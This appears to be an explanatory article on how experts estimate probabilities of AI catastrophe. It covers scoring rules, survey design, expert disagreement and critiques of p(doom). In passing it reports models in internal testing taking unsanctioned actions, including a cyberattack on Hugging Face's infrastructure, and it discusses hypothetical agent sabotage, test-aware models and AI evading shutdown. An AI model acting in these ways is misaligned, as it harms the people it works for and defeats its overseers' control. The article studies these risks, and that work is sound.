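# Eliciting probabilities of AI safety failures when data are scarce

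## What does it mean to put a probability on an AI safety failure?

An AI safety failure is an event in which an AI system causes or enables serious harm because someone misuses it, it malfunctions, or it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers and regulators increasingly want to know how likely such failures are before a system goes into use. For the most serious failures, there are few or no past cases to count, so they ask experts for probabilities. This is called expert elicitation when they follow a planned procedure for asking the questions and combining the answers. Often, however, a researcher states a number without following any such procedure.

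In September 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly backed Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). His own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans was ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

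The claim specifies an event, the death of every human, and a period of ten years. The event is more exact than the "doom" in p(doom), the usual shorthand for such estimates. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. However, Hubinger did not spell out how AI would kill everyone, as GDN Online remarked. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about rapid advances and self-improvement, so the system that would do the killing does not exist yet. It is also unclear whether the figure allows for governments or companies changing course. The figure of ">10%" is also only a lower bound, so it is consistent with both 11% and 90%.

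Later accounts made even the clear parts of the estimate less clear. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, though the article correctly gives the period as a decade. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% total would mean only 3 or 4% by 2030. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, called the figure close to the 10% that machine-learning researchers typically gave in a 2022 survey, but the survey question was about humanity losing control of advanced AI, which is a different event.

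### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear a safety alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The two interpretations reflect an old disagreement about what probabilities are.

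People tend to think of aircraft failures in terms of frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that, on the simplest frequency view, the probability of an attribute is the share of cases in a reference class that have it. A reference class is the set of past cases being counted. This view suits actuaries but breaks down for events that happen only once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. One can instead imagine tossing the coin forever and take the limit of the frequency. For Hubinger's claim, that would mean imagining an endless supply of Earths, and nobody can say what would happen on them.

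Choosing a reference class is a problem even when there are many cases. In the encyclopedia's example, a man wonders about his chance of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. The share who reach 80 presumably differs from class to class, and he cannot tell from frequencies alone which class to use.

Hubinger's number makes more sense as a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. The statistician Bruno de Finetti tied such numbers to bets. Your probability for an event is 10% if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A real bet on human extinction makes no sense, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. The usual solution is to ask what price a person regards as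 fair, whether or not anyone bets.

Subjective probabilities must still be consistent with one another. Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, access to its code for a year, and a panel reports a "5 to 20% chance of a serious sabotage incident". One panellist gives 12% to a first incident in the first half of the year, 6% to a first incident in the second half, and 15% to an incident at any time in the year. A trader could sell her two tickets for $12 and $6, each paying $100 if the first incident falls in the corresponding half, and buy from her for $15 a ticket that pays $100 if there is an incident at any time that year. Whatever the agent does, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps $3. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. People are open to a Dutch book if and only if their probabilities break the rules of probability. Probabilities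 that obey the rules are called coherent.

Uncertainty can also be divided into randomness, which is variation in the world itself, and ignorance (statisticians write "aleatoric" and "epistemic"). A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying in a given year, and according to standard physics, no amount of study can reveal whether a particular atom will decay that year. The uncertainty behind Hubinger's figure seems to be mostly ignorance, because nobody knows yet whether developers will find a way to align much more capable systems. The sabotage case involves both. Better tests might reveal whether the agent has any tendency to sabotage, but the occasions on which that tendency would show vary from day to day. A single probability combines randomness and ignorance without showing how much each contributes, although other tools, such as belief and plausibility measures, represent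 ignorance separately.

### Grading a forecast

With enough forecasts, one can check whether a person's subjective probabilities are calibrated. About one in ten of the events to which they gave 10% should happen, for example. But calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. The World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, includes a made-up year with rain on 105 of 365 days. Someone who announced a 29% chance of rain every morning would be almost perfectly calibrated, but would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities of rain on the wet days than on the dry ones.

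Scoring rules grade both at once. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives the sabotage incident 10%. If the year passes quietly the penalty is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If the incident happens it is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

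This rule is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% and states 10% expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Stating 5% to sound calm raises the expected penalty to 0.0925, and stating 30% to get attention raises it to 0.13. In general, a person who believes q and states p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

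The logarithmic score is proper too. Its penalty is

−ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The logarithmic penalty for a 10% forecast is 2.30 after an incident and 0.11 after a quiet year. The logarithmic and Brier rules diverge for probabilities well below 1%. If an incident occurs, the Brier penalty is 0.980 for a forecast of 1% and 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1%. The corresponding logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and the logarithmic penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite.

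A single score is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, earned the name over many questions. Scoring can't test forecasts of extinction at all, because nobody could calculate Hubinger's score unless humanity survived. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% would always score better than one who said 10%, whichever of them had judged the evidence better.

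### What goes into an estimate

Most formal attempts to estimate AI risk use a risk model, which is a diagram or set of equations that links the steps from a hazard to a harm and assigns each step a probability or size. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and sorts the inputs to such models into experiments, historical records and expert judgement.

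For the sabotage case, an experiment might put the agent in a mock company and count how often it tampers with the code. The workshop participants worried that models may notice when they are being tested, and that developers can game the tests. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, mostly indicate whether a capability exists and are a poor guide to how often people or AI systems will use it to do damage.

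Incident records describe real harm, but they are incomplete. Reporting is selective, and entries often note that something happened without detailing the tools or abilities involved. The common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Jackson and colleagues add that uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from an AI system's help, will become harder to measure. Measuring it requires knowing what people achieve without that help, and fewer and fewer attackers work without it.

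Expert judgement takes time and money, is open to well-known mental biases, and typically needs an experienced facilitator. Probability estimates made before a deployment still rely mainly on it, because the deployment has no incident record and every test took place in a different setting, so someone has to judge how far the evidence applies.

If the sabotage panel starts from the record of earlier agents, it has to choose which agents to count. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, cites an OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of records of coding agents at work that found no high-severity incident. He distinguishes these everyday agents from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and with their guardrails off. Agents of the second kind have caused trouble. Nolan reports that models in internal testing took unsanctioned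 actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. An agent with a year's access to a company's code resembles the everyday agents in its task and perhaps the second kind in how long it runs unwatched. Depending on which class the panel picks, sabotage looks either extremely rare or like something that has already happened on a small scale. The panel can't settle that choice from either record, so even an estimate based on plenty of data can depend on a judgement about which class to use. That judgement also requires data, since experts with nothing to calibrate on struggle to give informed answers.

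### What "5 to 20%" could mean

The panel's range has at least three readings, and they call for different responses.

A probability range could report disagreement among experts. Suppose five experts each give a single number, and their answers are 5%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The range is then 5% to 20%, and somebody has to choose an aggregation rule to combine the five answers into one. A plain average gives 11.6%. It is also useful to find out why the experts at 5% and 20% differ, because one of them may know something the other doesn't.

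A range of probabilities could instead describe one expert's uncertainty about a frequency. She considers what share of many similar companies would have an incident if they all ran the same agent for a year. She gives a 30% chance that the share is 5%, a 40% chance that it is 10%, and a 30% chance that it is 20%. Her probability for any one company is the weighted average, 11.5%. She can update this kind of range with evidence. If ten such companies get through the year without an incident, applying Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the low values, and her probability for the next company falls to 8.4%.

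People can go wrong when they collapse a spread of probabilities into one number. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 1.6% as its headline risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, which is the geometric mean of a wide spread of simulated forecasts. One reader summed up the spread as a 33.2% chance of living in a world where the risk is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance of living in one where it is above 35%. The higher-risk worlds alone contribute more than 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability, so 1.6% cannot be the fair betting price for someone who believes in that spread.

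The range could instead reflect variation between companies. The chance would be 5% where a human reviews every change the agent makes, and 20% where the agent can deploy changes unattended. In that case, there may be no doubt about either figure. A manager could quickly find out which one applies to their company, whereas the average would be wrong for both kinds of company.

A reader cannot tell from "5 to 20%" alone which of these the panel meant, and a real panel may well have mixed them.

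Even a single agreed number would mean nothing until the panel defined its terms. "Serious" could mean a lost day of work or something near the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which concerns risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Sabotage at one company might be fairly likely by the first standard and extremely unlikely by the second. The panel also needs a test for "sabotage", so that if the agent deletes a database, there is already an agreed way to tell a hostile act from a blunder. The period matters because a 10% probability each year becomes 27% over three years if the yearly risk stays the same. The figure is also a conditional estimate, meaning that it holds only if the assumed safeguards are in place. A probability that assumes human review throughout the year is of little use to the company for a year in which staff stop reviewing in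 March.

### Coherent, accurate, useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, objects to p(doom) partly because most people lack the elementary calibration training they would need to "express this number meaningfully" (*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*). A probability can be meaningful in several ways. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, how well it matches events, and how much it benefits decision-makers. A similar division works for probabilities of AI failures, with coherence as the first criterion.

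A set of estimates is meaningful in the sense of being coherent if no Dutch book exists against it. Any single number between 0 and 1 passes this test, including Hubinger's, and so do a panellist's estimates of 99.9% for sabotage and 0.1% for no sabotage. The test becomes useful only when people give several related numbers, as the panellist with the two half-years did. Coherence also differs from honesty, Murphy's first concern, because a person can sincerely report beliefs that are inconsistent with each other.

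Most people want a probability to be accurate, but accuracy can only be checked against outcomes. A panel that made hundreds of estimates about code-writing agents could eventually build a track record, but there will never be one for estimates of extinction. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Published figures run as high as 99.99%, so most of them must be far from whatever estimate the evidence best supports.

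A forecast's accuracy does not determine its usefulness. As the WMO guide points out, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right and helps no one, whereas a forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly and can still be valuable. Suppose the company can buy a safeguard for $300,000 that would prevent an incident costing $4 million. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of an incident is above 7.5%. If the range expresses one expert's ignorance, the company should buy the safeguard at her estimate of 11.5%. Ten years without an incident at similar companies would lower her estimate to 8.4%, which is still above the threshold, but twenty would lower it to 6.8%, and the company should then not buy. If the range expresses variation between companies, only the careless company should buy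 the safeguard. At a price of $1 million, the threshold rises to 25%, which is above the whole range, so narrowing the range would not change the decision.

Hubinger's figure can be useful in the same rough way. A government deciding whether to restrict the training of more capable systems needs to know that the chance is not as low as one in a million. It hardly needs to know whether the chance is 10% or 30%, because either would be intolerable in a plane or a drug. To rule out one in a million, it has to rely on the judgement of Hubinger and others like him about systems that nobody has built.

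## How far apart are experts' estimates, and what moves them?

Hubinger's ">10%" is one person's judgement. Several research teams have put similar questions to panels of experts, and the results for the years up to about 2030 range from 0.02% to 21.5%, a thousandfold difference. Most of that difference comes from asking about different events, but forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. In one study, 22 forecasters spent eight weeks discussing the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and the two sides' final estimates were more than a hundredfold apart.

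### What counts as harm

The 21.5% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk, including loss of privacy, fraud, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. For each, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

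Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The average was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, the two highest figures fell to about 12%, and the figure for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%, but no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the precautions only briefly, so different panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

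Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the top result as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The study's catastrophic level includes more than a million deaths, but it also includes more than $100 billion in financial losses and intangible harms such as global democratic collapse. An expert who expected $150 billion of AI-enabled fraud and no deaths would therefore assign points to the same level as one who expected an engineered pandemic.

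Losses could plausibly reach the financial threshold. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, which would come to about $105 billion over five years, though AI plays a part in only some of it. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when pilot testing showed that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They left the upper limit of the level below at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level.

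The averages for the 18 risks imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is no lower than the highest single figure, 21.5%. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, that chance would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates, however, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the panel for a joint probability. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both of the top two.

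The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about a more tightly defined event in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming that such an event would happen, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a roughly 15% chance of such an event by that date.

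The same panel gave far lower probabilities for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts' figures for extinction were lower still in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that the tournament's AI experts gave a median of 0.02% for AI-caused extinction by 2030. All these estimates cover roughly the same years:

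| Harm | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030, business as usual | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2031 | About 15% (product of medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | 1% if AI progress is rapid, 0.08% if slow (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
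| AI causes human extinction | By 2030 | 0.02% (median, from 2022) | Hadshar |

The top two rows seem to be in the wrong order, since a million deaths should be much less likely than 50 and the financial thresholds are the same. This may be partly because the Delphi panel could count intangible harm. It could also count losses that build up over time, because its question (reproduced in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*) asked about harm "over the next 5 years" and did not specify a single event.

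The two studies also summarised their answers differently. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while FRI reported medians, the middle answer when all are ranked. The mean and median of the same responses can differ widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answers to one question about human extinction had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

### How long, and in what kind of future

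Experts' estimates are higher for longer periods and, in LEAP, for faster AI progress. The tournament's AI experts gave median probabilities of extinction of 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. In LEAP, the median expert's probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it is slow.

These estimates are conditional on the speed of AI progress. FRI defined "slow" progress as a world in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" progress as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and two experts accept both figures for 2100. If one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%, their overall probabilities are 6% and 2.8%. They disagree about the speed of progress,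 but asking only for their overall numbers would make it look as if they disagree about danger.

In LEAP, forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

### Who agrees to answer

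Experts who choose to take part in these studies may not be typical. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. Other panellists nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Each panellist rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general, and may be most worried about their own specialism.

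AI Impacts, which surveys machine-learning researchers, tried to avoid this problem. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and wrote to all those whose email addresses they could find. They offered $50 for taking part, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitations obscured the topic to avoid attracting people with strong views on it. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They checked for response bias and found no sign of any large enough to change the results much, although the other 85% could still hold different opinions.

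Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities in that survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to seek the arguments out, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects.

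Selection was particularly strong in the 2022 tournament. It began with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked from June to October and could earn money for persuading others. The AI experts' final median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas, because spending months debating extinction with strangers is a much more unusual choice for an academic than for someone who already enters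 forecasting tournaments.

Tournament participants who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophes also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This suggests that the gap reflects different general views of how fragile the world is, as well as different views about AI.

Experts are not always more worried than superforecasters. In LEAP, the superforecasters gave the higher probability for an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The panels aren't the same, however. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes an effort to recruit the people policymakers would consult, such as highly cited scientists, economists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. Still, someone can easily think a deadly AI accident is likely and extinction extremely unlikely.

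### Changing only the question

Studies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them makes it hard to tell which differences affect the estimates. Grace and colleagues separated some of these differences by randomly assigning researchers to versions of a question. One group gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A second gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. A third answered the first version with "within the next 100 years" added.

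| Version of the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't exceed the total. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between the means with groups of this size, and the 2022 edition of the survey had the same pattern. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so none of them was incoherent, but researchers as a group gave a higher probability to the narrower event. Perhaps the second version reminded people of a specific story, which made the outcome easier to imagine.

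Adding the 100-year limit hardly changed the estimates. Either most researchers already had this century in mind, or they were not thinking about a time frame at all.

Almost all of them also answered a more general question. They assumed that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome a mean of 9%, which is lower than any mean in the table, even though the category was broader than extinction and the question assumed very advanced AI. Dividing up a fixed total apparently encouraged them to assign more probability to other outcomes.

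The same format may have pushed estimates up in the Delphi study. A panellist with no idea what to expect might have spread the 100 points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. Every panellist used the same format, so we can't tell from the results whether this happened.

Estimated dates are at least as sensitive to the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task better than humans, and asked the other half for the probability of this by fixed dates. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues did not know which was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which produced a forecast of 2047. A separate question, about when machines could do every *occupation*, produced 2116. That difference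 is harder to attribute to wording alone, because researchers who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and had not been told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Some changes to a question's wording don't change the answers. When Grace and colleagues added work on bias to their examples of AI safety research, researchers were as keen to prioritise safety research as before.

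The largest effect came from FRI's work with the public. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and the median for AI-caused extinction was 2%. In a follow-up, FRI asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the original answer, and the median for AI-caused extinction fell to 1 in 30 million.

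This test changed both the format of the answer and the examples people saw beforehand. One reader of FRI's announcement proposed separating the two by writing the same rare events as percentages. Another suspected that the format alone would matter, because people usually see percentages in contexts like elections and odds in contexts like lotteries. An FRI employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker could change an estimate several hundredfold. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, quote FRI's research director as saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

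Researchers can also misread their own wording. FRI revised an earlier LEAP report and the post *Introducing LEAP* because of an error over a question that asked respondents to predict the panel's own answers. People's predictions of what their colleagues will say can be quite different from their own beliefs.

### Why discussion changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views during the tournament's four months of discussion. Careless wording and misunderstandings therefore probably did not cause most of the disagreement, since careful discussion ought to have reduced it. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. As evidence,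 they note that participants with strong concerns about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

Some participants blamed the set-up. They wrote to each other in comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and found many of the notes hasty. One wanted to arrange calls to find out what was causing the disagreements. Another wondered whether dividing people into teams had made them stubborn.

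FRI tested these explanations again in April and May 2023, when it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, referred by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. This time, participants held video calls as well as written discussions. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

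FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that participants had not engaged or had not understood each other. FRI found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test it, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said such a finding would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If the evaluator found no such ability,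 the concerned group would be somewhat reassured. Learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

The evidence was stronger for the other two explanations, that the groups had different long-run expectations and different general worldviews. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics.

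This stubbornness is fairly common when researchers with opposing views collaborate. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Disagreement that better wording can't remove

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates in a popular podcast, sorts disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Better wording can resolve definitional disagreements. If one expert counts $100 billion of fraud as a catastrophe and another counts only mass death, they can agree on a definition and may find that they never disagreed. Reporting each group's answers in both "1 in X" and percentage formats would show which estimates depend on the format.

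In the paired study, the two groups disagreed about this century even when the question left little room for different definitions. FRI asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the concerned group's median was 32% while the skeptics' was 1%. The original gap almost vanished when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included severe falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The medians were then 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. But that was a different question, and a government deciding what to do in the next decade can't use their agreement on it to settle their disagreement about this century.

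The remaining disagreement was largely about which past events are relevant. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans on most continents often led to the extinction of large, less intelligent mammals. One reader of the study argued that the two sides were never in symmetrical positions, because a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain in detail why it will come.

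## Can a probability be justified without a record of similar events?

The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's study disagreed about which past events matter. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no past event is close enough to human extinction by AI to support a probability. They don't mind if researchers and companies make such forecasts. They object to governments using them, because governments impose costs on people and have to be able to explain why. Their argument has four premises:

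1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, with a theory of the process, or by appealing to the forecaster's own judgement.
2. AI extinction has no close reference class, and no theory yields a probability for it.
3. Judgement that rests on neither is a guess, and nobody can tell whose guesses are good.
4. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

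They conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They also draw the much stronger conclusion that governments should reject restrictions on AI development.

### Past cases and theories

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. They have to decide who counts as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Similar cases are harder to choose for political events. When Greece seemed close to leaving the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left it. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Forecasters can look up how often each happens and compare the rates.

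Proposed reference classes for human extinction caused by AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

Even a large record of similar events may not be enough to justify a probability. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The deaths follow a power law, so each time the death toll rises tenfold, the chance of an attack at least that deadly falls by a roughly constant factor. Extending the trend to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three tenfold increases in deaths,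 and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven tenfold increases that difference changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

A good enough theory can justify a probability without a record of similar events. In a story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and only the jewel's location is unknown.

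Asteroid impacts are the exception among extinction risks, because scientists have both a record and a theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger asteroids hit Earth. They can also use nuclear test data and physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and cause global agriculture to collapse. Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones is reasonable because the same physical laws apply to both.

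Today's AI incidents, such as the attack by models in internal testing on another company's infrastructure, may be less useful for predicting larger failures than small asteroids are for predicting large impacts. A much more capable system may behave differently from today's models, and developers can change their training and security after each incident. Human choices also limit asteroid estimates. *Eight reasons* notes that scientists can estimate how often a dinosaur-killing asteroid hits the Earth, but they have no reliable way to estimate whether humanity would deflect one. For AI, human choices affect every stage, including whether anyone builds the dangerous system.

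Some researchers have tried to supply a theory for AI by assuming that a system as capable as a human needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if it were right, it would only help predict when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

Economists had a similar debate a century ago. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) divided probabilities into three types that closely match the three kinds of justification in the first premise. A mathematician can calculate the chance of rolling a six without rolling a die. An insurer can find the chance that a building burns down only by counting fires. The third type, which Knight called "estimates", has "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a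 manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who forms an opinion about how the expansion will turn out and a second opinion about how far to trust the first. The situation is too unusual for statistics to be of much use.

Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Businesses can handle risk easily. A champagne producer who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting adds the loss to the price. This works because the losses average out over many bottles, but there is only one humanity, so its loss could not be averaged out in the same way.

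John Maynard Keynes (1937) made the same distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. He said that roulette isn't uncertain in his sense, but the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years are. For such things "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He thought that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust existing opinion and copy the majority. The resulting views can change suddenly, because so little supports them.

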